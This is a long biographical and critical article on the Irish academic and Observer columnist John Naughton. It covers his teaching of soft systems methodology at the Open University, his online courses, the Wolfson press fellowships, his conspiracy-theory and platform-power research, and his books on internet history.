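# John Naughton: career, books and Observer journalism

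## Education, systems engineering and the Open University

John Naughton (born 18 July 1946 in Ballina, County Mayo) is an Irish academic and journalist who writes about technology and its effects on society. He taught at the Open University (OU), the British distance-learning university, from 1972 to 2011, holds research and college posts in Cambridge, and has written for the *Observer*, a London Sunday newspaper, since 1987. "I've been an academic and a newspaper journalist all my working life," he said in a University of Cambridge staff profile in January 2013. He said he had "a foot in both graves", a phrase he borrowed from Conor Cruise O'Brien, another Irish *Observer* columnist.

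Naughton studied at University College Cork and then at Emmanuel College, Cambridge. Naughton (2026) dated his arrival in Cambridge to 1968 in *Friday 6 November, 2026*, a post on his blog Memex 1.1. No reliable source gives the subjects he read or the degrees he took. Naughton's own list of his posts and activities omits them, as does *Professor John Naughton*, a profile by Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy, which describes him as "by background a systems engineer". He began as an electrical engineer, working on the modelling and analysis of systems. In 1972 he became a lecturer in Systems at the Open University, which had begun teaching in 1971.

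### Systems thinking and Checkland's method

Systems thinking means studying a thing through the relations between its parts and its surroundings, rather than one part at a time. The Open University's online course *Managing Complexity* presents it as a way to handle situations that have no simple answers. By the 1960s engineers had their own version, systems engineering, which means starting from an objective, such as making a product at a certain rate and cost, and designing a system to meet it. Gwilym Jenkins founded a systems department at Lancaster University in the mid-1960s. He expected the same procedure to work on companies and public bodies, but Peter Checkland, whom he hired from the chemical company ICI, found that it did not.

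Checkland (2000) explained in *Soft Systems Methodology* that people in organisations often could not say what "the system" was or what it was for, and that this was usually why they had a problem. A director of the British Aircraft Corporation once asked the Lancaster team how to improve the Concorde project. The team treated it as an engineering project. Checkland saw only afterwards that it could just as defensibly be seen as a political project, since Britain was then trying to join the European Common Market and President de Gaulle had made the aircraft a test of British sincerity.

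Soft systems methodology, a method for problems whose participants disagree about what the problem is, came out of failures like this one. Checkland and Poulter (2010), in *Soft Systems Methodology*, defined it as a process in which people learn their way from finding out about a situation to taking action to improve it. Checkland's distinction between "hard" and "soft" is about where the system is, not whether a problem is technical or human. A hard systems thinker assumes that the world contains systems, some of which work badly and need re-engineering, while a soft systems thinker assumes that the world is a muddle and organises the inquiry into it as a system.

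An invented case, a hospital clinic that runs an hour late most afternoons, can illustrate the seven stages that Checkland set out in his 1981 book *Systems Thinking, Systems Practice*. In the first two stages, the analyst finds out how the situation looks to the people in it and draws it as a "rich picture": patients, receptionists, consultant, laboratory, booking office, and the friction between them. The consultant thinks ten minutes is too short for a new patient. The manager books three people into one slot because some never turn up. The patients think nobody respects their time. The analyst then shows them all the picture and asks what is wrong with it. When Lancaster researchers did this with a health authority and one of its hospitals, the drawing was so tangled that it became known as "the briar patch", and the researchers learned a good deal about the culture of the place from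 people's corrections.

Stage three turns the competing views into "root definitions", short statements of purpose in the form "do P, by means of Q, in order to help achieve R". To the consultant, the clinic might be a system to diagnose each patient, by giving each case the time it needs, in order to improve treatment. To the manager, it might be a system to shorten the waiting list, by booking more patients than there are slots, in order to meet the hospital's targets. Each definition has to state what changes into what, and the worldview that makes the change worthwhile. Checkland warns against the common mistake of confusing the thing that changes with the resources the change uses up. In the clinic, the patient changes from undiagnosed to diagnosed, and the consultant's hours are a resource.

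In stage four the analyst works out the smallest set of activities that a definition implies, usually between five and nine. For the consultant's version, these might be judging from the referral letter how long the case will take, booking a slot to match, getting the test results beforehand, seeing the patient and recording the decision. Two more activities monitor and correct the rest, using three criteria: whether the patient leaves with a diagnosis, whether the clinic uses as few resources as it can, and whether the whole process improves anyone's treatment.

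The model is a source of questions about the clinic rather than a description of it, a point Checkland says many people struggle with. In stage five the analyst compares it with the real clinic and asks, for instance, who, if anyone, reads the referral letters to judge how long each appointment should be. The debate that follows leads to stage six, the search for changes that are both desirable in light of the models and feasible for these particular people. Longer slots for new patients might meet both tests, but fining the consultant for lateness probably would not in a hospital where managers depend on the consultant's goodwill. The participants need to reach what Checkland calls an accommodation, a course of action that people with conflicting interests can live with, even if they disagree about what the clinic is for. In stage seven they act, which changes the situation and starts another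 round. Checkland later came to see the seven-stage diagram as too mechanical for experienced users, who move back and forth between the stages, though he still thought it useful for teaching.

### Naughton's rules

Naughton's contribution was in teaching Checkland's method. In *Peter Checkland*, the text of a talk at a Lancaster symposium in Checkland's honour, Naughton (2012) called discovering Checkland's work a pivotal moment in his own professional life. Checkland's master's students had a year to absorb the method, and many had worked in industry. The OU students were part-time undergraduates, often new to study, and the Systems staff met them face to face only at a one-week summer school.

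Naughton wrote a *Reader's Guide to Checkland*, which began as a stencilled booklet passed from hand to hand and later became a unit of T301, the third-level Systems course. It took students through Checkland's original article, set out the rules of the method and added some remarks on the philosophy behind it. The guide and case studies by Naughton's colleagues formed the basis for a group project at summer school, which introduced thousands of students to the method. From this experience Naughton concluded that he was a "road builder", someone who makes a road for the many people who cannot follow the trail that thinkers like Checkland blaze through the jungle.

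Naughton's one addition to soft systems methodology came out of this work. He separated constitutive rules, which people must follow to claim they are using the methodology at all, from strategic rules, which help them choose among the moves open to them. The distinction resembles that between the rules of chess and advice about openings. An analyst who went straight from the picture of the clinic to new booking software would have broken a constitutive rule, but could choose whether to sort the early findings under structure, process and climate, which is a strategic matter. Checkland credits the idea to a commentary that Naughton wrote for OU students in 1977, four years before his article "Theory and Practice in Systems Research" appeared in the *Journal of Applied Systems Analysis*.

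Checkland endorsed a version of the rules in his 1981 book, but by 1990 he had moved away from the seven stages on which they rested, and he and Jim Scholes proposed a new set of constitutive rules. In her 1997 thesis, Sue Holwell found the new set too loose, because someone who had merely drawn a rich picture could claim to have used the method, and incomplete, because it left out the method's assumptions. Checkland accepted her revision. He wanted rules that suited practice more than teaching, but granted that beginners still need definite stages, as Naughton had held. The question of what counts as using the method has since been applied more widely than Naughton's answer to it. In *The Non-Codified Use of Problem Structuring Methods*, Yearworth and White extended the constitutive idea, which they attribute to Checkland, to a family of related methods, so that they could recognise the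 use of these methods in engineering firms where nobody had named them.

Soft systems methodology never became fashionable, and in the 2012 talk Naughton tried to explain why. The work is hard and unspectacular, and it produces an agenda of possible changes when clients would like a solution. But he put most of the blame on the influence of Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science. Kuhn argued in 1962 that a mature science works within a paradigm, a shared set of beliefs, methods and standards, until unsolved anomalies pile up and a new paradigm replaces it. Social scientists and management scholars concluded that a respectable discipline must have a paradigm, and looked for one. Naughton argued that in physics, evidence from the natural world eventually exposes a bad paradigm, but in other fields one can last for decades because journals, appointments and grants depend on it. His main example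 was economics, where he thought a preference for abstract models had left the profession blind to the banking crisis of 2008. He thought systems academics were similarly retreating from the mess of real organisations into network theory and complexity theory.

The argument is weaker on systems than on economics. Naughton's evidence that the method worked was the testimony of executives, consultants and academics at a seminar in The Hague, all of whom already knew Checkland's work. Checkland had conceded in 1972 that such testimony cannot settle the matter, because users who report success cannot know that an improvised approach would have done worse. The method may have stayed obscure simply because nobody could demonstrate its benefits.

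### Public understanding of technology

In July 2002 the OU made Naughton Professor of the Public Understanding of Technology. Such understanding means knowing enough about a technology to judge its effects on oneself and society. He argued for it on political grounds, telling the University of Cambridge that technical developments that most people know very little about are changing their options as citizens, and that "Democracies require that citizens understand things." He gave the example of social networks, whose users think they are getting a free service and do not see that the company is selling them as its product.

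Technical training has a different purpose. A person can learn to run a Facebook page expertly without asking how Facebook makes its money. Nigel Cross, an OU professor of design, similarly held that general design education for laypeople needs very different aims from specialist education for future designers. Promotion differs again, because it succeeds only if people adopt the technology, whereas someone who understands a technology may decide to refuse it. The distinction between education and promotion needs some care in Naughton's case, because Weller (2020), in *25 Years of OU*, remembered him as one of the university's big internet enthusiasts, and Naughton's own list of activities includes investing in technology start-ups.

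He had taught the subject for two decades before he held the chair. With Cross he designed two versions of the OU's technology foundation course, *Living with Technology*. The Open University's *OU Study Materials*, an archive list, dates the first, T101, to 1980, the year Naughton was promoted to senior lecturer. The Open University's *Living with technology* (1989) is an audio programme for the second, T102. Together the courses introduced more than 50,000 students to technological ideas. During the 1980s Naughton was also a key member of the team that brought personal computers into OU teaching, according to the Open University's *Professor John Naughton On Using Systems Thinking In Practice*. Jake Chapman, a professor in the same department, shared that work. The Open University's *Jake Chapman On Using Systems Thinking In Practice* credits him with a major part in the materials for students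 working on computers at home. The Independent reported that by 1996 a new version of the foundation course was linking up to 4,500 students by computer.

Naughton next worked on putting a whole course online. In 1998 Martin Weller, a younger colleague, showed him a mock-up of a course website, and the two developed it with Gary Alexander outside the university's formal procedures. Many colleagues told them that online study was a fad or unfair to students, and the OU's own market research suggested limited demand. Weller credits Naughton, who was highly regarded in the university, with dealing with the institution's doubts. Their chance came when the faculty realised that it had no replacement ready for its ageing foundation course.

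The result was T171, *You, Your Computer and the Net*, the OU's first major online course. It ran part-time over 32 weeks. The first module taught basic computer skills; the other two used popular histories of the personal computer and the internet to introduce the technology, the industry and their effects on society. Students built websites instead of taking a final exam. About 850 people took the pilot in 1999. More than 12,000 registered for 2000, when the OU ran the course twice, and Weller puts that year's total at nearly 15,000. Over half were women, which was unusual for a computing course. The OU had to recruit nearly 600 online tutors.

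*Factors affecting students' satisfaction on a web course* (Mason and Weller, 2000) evaluated the pilot as a dialogue between Robin Mason, the evaluator, and Weller, who chaired the course team and so was defending his own work. The main complaint challenged the idea behind the course. Nearly a third of students were dissatisfied with the amount of skills training, and one wrote, "I'm not interested in how the Internet started; I want a job." Two thirds of the roughly 150 who returned questionnaires liked the balance, and Weller kept to it. The OU rewrote its preparatory material to tell students that this was "an academic course, and not a training course".

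Students also complained about group work with people they had never met, tutors who neglected their online discussions, and the workload, which some beginners put at three to five times that of other courses. The OU cut the first module slightly and gave novices more time to prepare. Still, 84 per cent of respondents called the second module enjoyable or very enjoyable, though this may overstate students' enjoyment because those who had dropped out were unlikely to respond. Students who withdrew mostly blamed work or family, as on other OU courses.

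Herman (2002) compared retention and pass rates, which satisfaction scores do not measure, for 9,000 students in Britain and 200 in Singapore who took T171 in 2001. She found a striking difference between the two groups, although both used the same website and set books, and tried to explain it by culture. The OU replaced T171 in October 2005. By then the material was dating, enrolment was falling, and the course did not give students all the skills they needed for higher-level study, much as the dissatisfied third of the pilot students had said.

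In 2001 Naughton set up the Relevant Knowledge programme, a suite of short online courses on current issues in technology, which he directed until 2009. He retired from the OU at the end of September 2011, when it made him emeritus professor, and became Vice-President of Wolfson College, Cambridge, on 1 October.

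## Cambridge: Wolfson College and research on technology and democracy

Naughton became Vice-President of Wolfson College in 2011. He had reportedly been a fellow there since 1991, and he had directed its Press Fellowship Programme since 1996. He was Vice-President until September 2015, according to the Open University, and is now an emeritus fellow. In 2013 he told the University of Cambridge that he liked how much Wolfson dealt with the outside world. It had 800 students of about 70 nationalities, and he wanted more visitors and more public activity. He has reportedly also been an adjunct professor at University College Cork, where he had studied, though he does not include this in his own list of posts.

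### The press fellows

The Press Fellowship Programme brings mid-career journalists to Cambridge for about ten weeks between April and June. Wolfson College's *What is the Press Fellowship?* stresses that it is not a course. Journalists from any country and any medium can apply with a research proposal. Fellows become members of the college, work on their own projects under "light but serious" supervision, and meet outside speakers. Wolfson College described one year's seminars as ranging from advertising practice to surveillance capitalism, the business of profiting from data about people's behaviour.

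The journalists and their projects vary widely. Wolfson College's *2025 Press Fellows arrive at Wolfson* (2025) introduced a Malaysian television editor who wanted to know whether audiences would trust news fact-checked by AI, a Kashmiri reporter studying the erosion of press freedom in India, and a Kenyan cartoonist studying what political cartoons do for democracy. Each project has to fit one of the programme's broad themes. These were once the media in a networked world, better reporting of business and science, and the role of free media in democratic government, and the college has since added the implications of AI for journalism.

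Most fellows have to find their own funding. The exception is the Derek Ingram fellowship, which pays all the costs of a journalist from a Commonwealth country. Self-funding probably favours people with the support of an employer or sponsor, and the 2025 group included a vice-president of corporate communications at Malaysia's sovereign wealth fund.

The programme began in 1982. By December 2025 it had hosted more than 370 journalists from 47 countries, according to Wolfson College's *Applications closed* (2025), which still named Naughton as director. Former fellows describe their time there as transformative, but the college publishes their comments in notices meant to attract applicants. Nobody seems to have compared their later work with that of journalists who did not take part.

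### Libraries in a digital age

From 2008 to 2012 Naughton was also academic adviser to the Arcadia Project at Cambridge University Library. The project examined what an academic library should do once its readers, especially undergraduates, can find so much online. According to Cambridge University Library's *Arcadia Programme*, a grant from the Arcadia Fund paid for fellows to come to Cambridge and work on ways to serve users in "a networked world". There were 19 fellows in all.

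One was Tony Hirst of the OU, who spent the autumn of 2009 looking for "quick wins", small changes that would show librarians what new technology could do for them. In *Arcadia Project Review*, Hirst explained that he built on earlier fellows' work where he could and documented his own on a blog as he went. By October 2010 the project's plans extended well beyond the library's own services. Arcadia Project's *Fellowships and Projects* (2010) announced a smartphone app, a crowdsourced book of the fellows' reports and a symposium on how online search was affecting health care.

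### Who believes in conspiracy theories

Naughton has done his own research in Cambridge at the Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities (CRASSH), where he is a senior research fellow. He led Conspiracy and Democracy, a project on conspiracy theories in democratic societies, with the historian Richard Evans and the political theorist David Runciman. The Leverhulme Trust funded the project, which ran from 2013 to 2018.

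In August 2018 the polling company YouGov questioned 11,523 adults for the project in Britain, France, Germany, Hungary, Italy, Poland, Portugal, Sweden and the United States. They saw a list of statements and marked the ones they thought were true. University of Cambridge's *Brexit and Trump voters more likely to believe in conspiracy theories* gave the main results. The share who thought their government was hiding the truth about immigration was 48 per cent in Hungary, 35 per cent in Germany, 30 per cent in Britain and 21 per cent in the United States. In Portugal 42 per cent believed that a secret group controls world events, against 12 per cent in Sweden. A quarter of French respondents thought that someone was concealing the harm vaccines do. The widest gaps were between voters within a country:

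| Per cent of each group | Brexit voters | Remain voters | Trump voters | Clinton voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government is hiding the truth about immigration | 47 | 14 | 44 | 12 |
| Muslim immigration is part of a plan to make Muslims the majority | 31 | 6 | 41 | 3 |
| Rejected every statement | 29 | 50 | 16 | 50 |

Hugo Leal, a researcher on the project, concluded that conspiracy theories are "mainstream rather than marginal beliefs". Whether he is right depends on what survey respondents meant when they agreed with a statement. Walter and Drochon list all the statements in *Conspiracy Thinking in Europe and America*. The first was that "a few people will always run things in this country anyway", which a political scientist could accept without believing in any plot. Agreeing with one statement was enough to count as believing in a conspiracy theory, and in the European countries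 between 52 and 85 per cent of people agreed with at least one. Someone who agreed that the government hides the number of immigrants may have suspected a cover-up, or may just have distrusted the official figures. People may also hide beliefs that others would mock, in which case the survey would undercount believers.

The survey cannot show a trend either, because it measured each country only once. It also cannot show that conspiracy beliefs led anyone to vote for Brexit or Trump, because the same politicians might have influenced both a person's beliefs and their vote.

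Walter and Drochon partly avoided the problem by looking at the pattern of answers instead of single statements. People who accepted one theory tended to accept others, even on unrelated subjects, so they used a statistical technique called factor analysis to extract what the answers had in common and give each person a score for general conspiracy thinking. In Hungary the immigration statement did not fit the pattern, so they left it out of the score. Hungary's figure on immigration, the highest of any country in the study, therefore probably reflects something particular to Hungarian politics as well as conspiracy thinking.

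They then tried to predict the scores of the 6,926 people with complete data. The best predictors were being on the right, distrusting public figures, believing that a higher force such as fate decides what happens in life, and thinking that the political system was broken. Education made no difference once they allowed for differences between countries. The model accounted for only 12.6 per cent of the variation between people.

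Countries mattered even less, accounting for about 2 per cent. When the survey came out, Drochon suggested that belief in a secret world government was higher in unequal countries with weaker democracies, and that public policy might therefore reduce it. The later paper found no substantial effect of inequality or the quality of democracy on conspiracy thinking in general. Both findings could be right, since the first concerns a single statement, but the second makes a political remedy seem less likely to work. Walter and Drochon did not rule out such effects, because all nine countries were fairly rich democracies and a wider range of countries might have shown larger ones.

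### Platform power

Naughton and Runciman also ran a smaller two-year project at CRASSH, Technology and Democracy, on what digital technology means for democratic politics. Naughton dated it to 2013–2015 in remarks that the Open University published, while the Minderoo Centre's profile of him gives 2014–2016.

His academic writing on the subject concerns the power of large technology companies, which he also covers in his newspaper columns. In July 2016 he attended a workshop on "digital dominance" at the London School of Economics and wrote a post about it advising readers to forget the "digital" bit. The collection *Digital Dominance*, edited by Martin Moore and Damian Tambini, followed in 2018. Oxford University Press lists Naughton's contribution, "Platform Power and Responsibility in the Attention Economy", as chapter 15.

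Naughton holds that people must agree on what kind of power platform companies have before anyone can curb them. He started from the political theorist Steven Lukes's three kinds of power: making people do things they don't want to do, stopping them from doing things they want to do, and shaping how they think. A platform can do all of these to some degree. It can make users accept new terms, remove an app from its store, or decide which news appears first. Naughton thought the list needed a fourth kind, which Belshaw, in *Platform power and infrastructure*, connects with control of infrastructure. A company that owns the marketplace, the app store or the servers sets the terms on which others can do business. Amazon, for example, rents computing power to start-ups and can see from their combined usage which kinds of business are growing, and so which might become rivals or be worth buying.

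In an essay for Prospect, Naughton traced this power to five properties of digital technology. Four tend to produce winner-takes-all markets. They include lock-in, where one company's technical standard becomes the whole industry's, and "power law" distributions, in which a few firms get nearly all the business. The fifth, which he found the most disturbing, is the capacity for comprehensive surveillance.

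In *The evolution of digital dominance*, the opening chapter of the same collection, Barwise and Watkins (2018) explain the economics in more detail. Software costs a lot to develop and almost nothing to copy, so the firm with the most customers has the lowest cost per customer. A communications service also becomes more useful as more people join. Ten members can form 45 pairs and twenty can form 190, so a newcomer with half the members offers far less than half the connections. Other platforms bring together two groups, such as drivers and passengers, and each group joins because the other is there. More users also produce more data, which the company uses to improve the service and attract still more users. Once people have settled in, the cost and trouble of switching keep them there.

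The case for responsibility is that nobody holds this power to account. Users of a dominant platform cannot vote it out as they could a government, and they often have no good alternative, unlike customers of an ordinary firm. In the attention economy, platforms sell their users' time and attention to advertisers, and decisions made for commercial reasons also affect what citizens read and argue about. It is hard to see why a company that profits from arranging public debate should be able to treat the results as entirely its users' doing.

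Even if dominance does not last, replacing the dominant firms every decade or two does not make them accountable to the public. Barwise and Watkins describe a sixty-year pattern in which new markets overshadow old ones, as personal computers overshadowed IBM's mainframes. But IBM still dominated mainframes when they wrote, and the firms that overtook it became dominant in turn.

A better reply is to question whether platforms have harmed democracy. *Technology and democracy*, a 2021 paper that happens to share the project's name, notes that some commentators blame the internet for the retreat of democracy, others celebrate it as a tool of liberation, and both have evidence. The conspiracy survey gives the critics little support. People who got news from social media scored higher on conspiracy thinking, but the gap was little more than a third of that between right and left, and conspiracy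 thinkers may simply prefer social media to newspapers. These points weaken the claim of harm to democracy, but they don't change the imbalance of power between companies and users.

I think the hardest objection to answer is that responsibility can add to the power it is meant to check. A company that has to answer for the falsehoods on its platform must decide what is false, and a dominant company would then be deciding for much of the public. Tambini's chapter points to a different remedy. According to Wilson's (2018) summary in *Book Reviews*, the chapter argues that the problem with online campaigning is Facebook's dominance, and that more networks would make it less serious. Naughton's argument can survive this objection if the responsibilities restrain a company without making it a judge of speech, as a duty to disclose how it ranks posts or a limit on the data it collects would. According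 to Ioannidi, Tambini told the audience at the book's launch that the book was meant to define problems more than to solve them, and Naughton's search for a taxonomy of power fits that description.

### The Minderoo Centre

The Technology and Democracy project led to a more permanent body, the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy. Naughton and Steven Connor, the director of CRASSH, founded the centre there in 2020 with money from the Minderoo Foundation, an Australian philanthropic organisation. It was the first in an international network of research centres that the foundation funded with the aim of rebalancing power "in a networked world" (Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, 2022). The centre describes the "uncontrolled accumulation of power by technology companies" as a major threat to democracy and the natural environment, a position close to Naughton's own.

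The centre has since left CRASSH and, on 20 July 2026, joined the Cambridge Institute for Sustainability Leadership, a part of the university that works with business leaders and policymakers. The institute's *Bringing responsible AI and business leadership together* (2026) announced a new gift of £3 million over three years from the Minderoo Foundation and said that the centre would help businesses deal with the spread of AI. That is a different emphasis from studying corporate power, and the two could conflict if the centre advised companies it was also investigating.

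Gina Neff runs the centre as executive director. The centre's website lists Naughton as chair of its advisory board, though his profile there still gives the CRASSH address and may date from before the move.

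## Books on the history and meaning of the internet

Naughton wrote about the engineers who built the internet long before he studied the companies that dominate it. *A Brief History of the Future* (1999) tells how a research network that the US military funded in the 1960s led to the World Wide Web. The book is partly a memoir. In its review of the American edition, Publishers Weekly noted that Naughton traced his obsession with communication to a childhood interest in short-wave radio in rural Ireland.

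### The engineers and the open network

Naughton credited the internet to people most of its users have never heard of. Tony Durham retold the main story in his Times Higher Education review, *Sex and drugs and serious thought* (2000). In 1964 the American Paul Baran proposed sending information in small labelled packets, and Donald Davies had the same idea independently in Britain a year later. British engineers then persuaded the Americans to use packets on the Arpanet, the military's new research network. Most of its sites were universities, which mainly sent graduate students, including Vint Cerf, Steve Crocker and Jon Postel, to work out the network's rules. The students circulated their ideas as "requests for comments" and kept nothing secret. Naughton saw this as the origin of open-source software, which programmers develop together and give away.

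The web also grew out of much older ideas. In the 1930s Vannevar Bush imagined a machine for retrieving documents. Doug Engelbart and Ted Nelson developed the idea of linking them, and Bill Atkinson's HyperCard program of 1987 let people make links, but only within their own hard disk. Tim Berners-Lee made links that worked across the internet. When Marc Andreessen produced a browser that could show pictures in 1993, Berners-Lee thought it frivolous and the two had a row, but the pictures did much to make the web popular.

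When someone in Cork sends a photograph over the internet to a friend in Cambridge, the sender's computer cuts it into packets and labels each one with the destination address and its place in the sequence. It passes them to a router, a machine that reads the address and forwards each packet to another router nearer Cambridge. Other people's packets share the same lines, whereas a call on an old telephone network tied up a line from one end to the other, even during silences. If a line fails, the routers can use a different one, so packet 12 may arrive before packet 9. The friend's computer puts the packets in order, and if packet 9 never arrives, the sender's computer sends it again.

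In *Why the arrival, not the journey, matters*, a talk at Chatham House in London, Naughton recalled that communications experts, mostly at the telephone company AT&T, had insisted that packet switching would never work. Their hostility led Baran to withdraw his proposal for a prototype, which delayed the project by most of a decade.

The routers in this example do the same job whether the packets hold a photograph, a phone call or a virus. Cerf and Robert Kahn designed the internet this way in the 1970s, when they had to connect the Arpanet to networks they did not control, including a French one, a British one and one at the University of Hawaii. Naughton explained their two principles in Beyond the Book's interview *The Web at 25* (2014). Nobody would own or control the whole network, and its designers would not tailor it to any particular use. It would be a "dumb network" that tried to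 deliver packets and left everything else to the computers at its edges, which engineers call the end-to-end principle.

An inventor therefore only has to write software for the two ends. If the person in Cork thought of a new kind of game, she and her friend could install it and start playing, whereas a new service on the old telephone network might have required the company to change its exchanges. Naughton gave real examples in an *Observer* essay that South Africa's Mail & Guardian republished as *The internet* (2010). Berners-Lee put the code for the web on an internet server in 1991 without asking anyone. In 1999 the teenager Shawn Fanning did the same with Napster, a program for sharing music files, which gained more than 60 million users before the record industry shut it down. People who wrote spam and viruses did not need permission either. Naughton called the internet "a global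 machine for springing surprises", and could not see how anyone would prevent the bad surprises without losing the good ones.

The design explains how the web could appear, but not why the web, or the internet itself, beat the alternatives. Durham complained that the book dwelt on geniuses and decisive moments and left out the false starts. In the 1980s the internet's rules competed with IBM's own system and a sprawling set of official international standards, and as late as 1988 the internet's ability to survive was questioned in a leading computing journal. Without an account of these rivals, readers can't tell how much of the internet's success was due to its openness and how much to luck. Openness also had limits, as Naughton acknowledged to Beyond the Book. Most home computers in the early 1990s lacked the power to do more than request and display pages, so those who could afford powerful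 servers and fast connections did the publishing. He estimated that blogs and similar tools took about a decade to correct this imbalance, and by then the big companies had a head start.

Durham still thought Naughton was brilliant at persuading readers that the internet was worth defending, and preferred his prose to Marshall McLuhan's. Johnson (2001) thought Naughton was at his best tracing the line from Bush to Andreessen, where the story moves most smoothly from one person to the next.

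### A general-purpose technology

Naughton's later history relied less on individuals. *The evolution of the Internet* (Naughton, 2016), an article in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, argued that politics, ideology and economics had shaped the network along with its technology. The article's main idea was that the internet had become a general-purpose technology, one that changes whole economies well beyond its original field, as steam and electricity did.

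In his Chatham House talk to launch the journal, Naughton used the dot-com bubble as an example. Telecommunications companies spent heavily in the 1990s on fibre-optic cable for an online economy that had barely started. Some of them went bankrupt after the crash of March 2000, but later businesses used the cables. Investors in the railway mania of the 19th century similarly lost their money, and the mail-order industry grew up on the tracks they had paid for. Naughton suggested that Uber and Airbnb might be the modern equivalent of mail order. He also warned against telling the internet's history as a tale of inexorable progress, which is close to the fault Durham had found in Naughton's book 16 years earlier.

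### Nine ideas

Naughton's next book on the subject was *From Gutenberg to Zuckerberg*, which Quercus published in January 2012, according to his agent, David Higham. He wrote it for the same reason he had argued for the public understanding of technology. While working on it, he gave a talk called *What do people really need to know about the Net?*, in which he asked what the smallest set of concepts was that a layperson would need to make sense of the internet.

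He took the number from George Miller, a psychologist who reported in 1956 that people can hold about seven items in short-term memory, plus or minus two. Naughton settled on the upper limit and wrote nine chapters. Miller's finding is about what someone can keep in mind at one moment, so it says little about how many chapters a reader can absorb over a week, but it gave Naughton a reason to leave things out. The library catalogue of the University of Southern Indiana lists the chapters, and the 2010 essay had already summarised their ideas in a slightly different order:

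1. **Take the long view.** People tend to overestimate what a new communications technology will do soon and underestimate what it will do eventually.
2. **The web is not the net.** The internet is like railway track and signalling, and the web is one of several kinds of train that run on it.
3. **Disruption is a feature, not a bug.** An open network will keep producing surprises because its designers meant it to.
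4. **Think ecology, not just economics.** Economists study scarcity, but information online is abundant, and millions of small publishers live alongside a few giants.
5. **Complexity is the new reality.** Organisations used to cope by buying competitors and standardising products, which no longer works well.
6. **The network is now the computer.** People's files and programs are moving from their own machines to distant servers.
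7. **The web is evolving.** It began as pages to read, became a place to take part, and might become a store of data that software could interpret.
8. **Copyright law no longer makes sense.** A computer cannot even display a web page without copying it, and the law dates from a time when copying was hard.
9. **Orwell and Huxley are the bookends of the future.** George Orwell feared control through surveillance and Aldous Huxley feared control through pleasure, and the internet is well suited to both.

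Naughton's systems background is clearest in his ideas about complexity. In *The State of Informed Bewilderment*, Naughton (2018) borrowed the idea of a viable system from cybernetics, the study of control and communication. A viable system can handle the complexity of its surroundings, usually by reducing it. For example, Henry Ford sold one car in one colour, and universities reduce everything a person might want to learn to a list of courses. Naughton thought the information environment had since changed from something like a desert into something like a rainforest, and that many institutions could no longer cope with it. He expected them to change painfully over the next fifty to a hundred years.

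Reviewers mostly liked *From Gutenberg to Zuckerberg* as an introduction. Boing Boing (2014) reprinted Cory Doctorow's review, which recommended it to intelligent people "who don't quite get" the internet. Publishers Weekly (2013) praised it for avoiding scare tactics. Kirkus Reviews (2013) liked it but said most of it would be familiar to readers of Malcolm Gladwell or Jaron Lanier.

In *Cybertopia, Dystopia Or More Of The Same* (2012), the New Zealand librarian Bruce White examined Naughton's book alongside books by Nicholas Carr, Neil Postman, Clay Shirky and Evgeny Morozov. He recommended Naughton's to anyone with time for only one of the five. But he thought it largely ignored the online culture of the 1980s and the possibility that Gopher, a rival system for finding documents, might have won instead of the web. He also found its examples of popular creativity weak. Naughton admired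 the joke subtitles that people added to a scene from *Downfall*, a film about Hitler's last days, but White pointed out that the jokes depended on a serious, professionally made film.

### The pollster on the bridge

Naughton argues in the book for taking the long view, partly through a thought experiment he has repeated for more than a decade. Gutenberg printed his first Bibles in Mainz in 1455. Naughton imagines a pollster on the bridge there in 1473, asking passers-by how likely printing is to undermine the Catholic Church, power the Reformation, make modern science possible, create new social classes and change people's idea of childhood. Nobody could have known, but in his view printing did all of these things. When he wrote the book, the web was about as old as printing was in 1473, so nobody could yet know what it would do. He told Beyond the Book that anyone who claims to know is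 "either a fool or a charlatan".

This is a good warning against confident forecasts, but it can't show that the web matters as much as printing. The pollster asks only about things that turned out to happen. People on the bridge would have known just as little about the long-term effects of a new wine press, even if those effects turned out to be trivial. In the 2010 essay Naughton was careful to ask readers to imagine that the two changes were comparable, and wrote "If I'm right". By 2013 the University of Cambridge was reporting his belief that the internet would affect thought, politics and society as profoundly as the printing press had. By his own argument, it was too early to make such a long-term forecast. The case for the web's importance has to rest on other evidence, such as the industries it had already disrupted.

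Naughton's account of Martin Luther suggests a better reason why nobody in Mainz could have known. In *The State of Informed Bewilderment*, he explained that Luther understood the economics of printing. Paper was expensive and a book tied up a printer's money, but a single folded sheet made an eight-page pamphlet that could sell quickly, especially in German rather than Latin. In 1473, Luther would not be born for another ten years. The Reformation depended on how he used the press as well as on the press itself, which fits Naughton's later view that technology is only one of the forces in history. In the pollster's questions, printing is the only cause.

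Naughton has moved the date of the experiment forward as the web has aged. He set it in 1472 in the 2010 essay, in 1476 in 2014, in about 1478 in 2017 and in 1485 in his review of Jeff Jarvis's *The Gutenberg Parenthesis* (Naughton, 2023), where he still thought people "as naively ignorant" about the future as the inhabitants of Mainz. On the same reckoning, it is now 1488, and the equivalent of Luther's protest of 1517 is due in 2055. Naughton does not say how old the web must be before the pollster's answers are worth having, so he can repeat the argument every year whatever happens.

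It also assumes that printing and the web develop at the same speed. By Naughton's own figures, about 1.8 billion people, 27 per cent of the world, were using the internet 17 years after the web went mainstream. Printing had reached a far smaller share of humanity by 1472, so more of the web's effects may have been visible at the same age.

Naughton foresaw some of the internet's effects. In 2010 he called it the nearest thing yet to a perfect surveillance machine, three years before Edward Snowden revealed how extensively intelligence agencies were using it for surveillance. He also warned that people were sleepwalking into dependence on other companies' servers. He was less accurate about the "semantic web", in which pages would carry labels telling software what they meant, since software has learned to interpret ordinary text without them. That is a respectable record for someone writing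 so early in the internet's history, though its most distant effects may still be out of sight.

### Theses, a diary and a book in progress

Luther also inspired *95 Theses about Technology*, a website that Naughton launched in October 2017 for the 500th anniversary of Luther's theses. It criticised what he called the Church of Technopoly, according to The Irish Times' *The modern-day Martin Luther challenging the Church of Technopoly*. The name alludes to Postman, and Naughton counted everyone as a member of this church, which worships digital technology. After two books and decades of columns, he could not tell whether his writing had any effect, and he wanted to try a form that readers could dip into.

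For Naughton, a thesis is a clear statement meant to start an argument, and its author need not believe it. One such thesis is that technology is the art of arranging the world so that you don't have to experience it. It made him think of a Rolling Stones concert at Glastonbury, where most of the crowd held up their phones instead of simply watching. He took this to mean that they were distancing themselves from the event, though some may have been filming it because it mattered to them.

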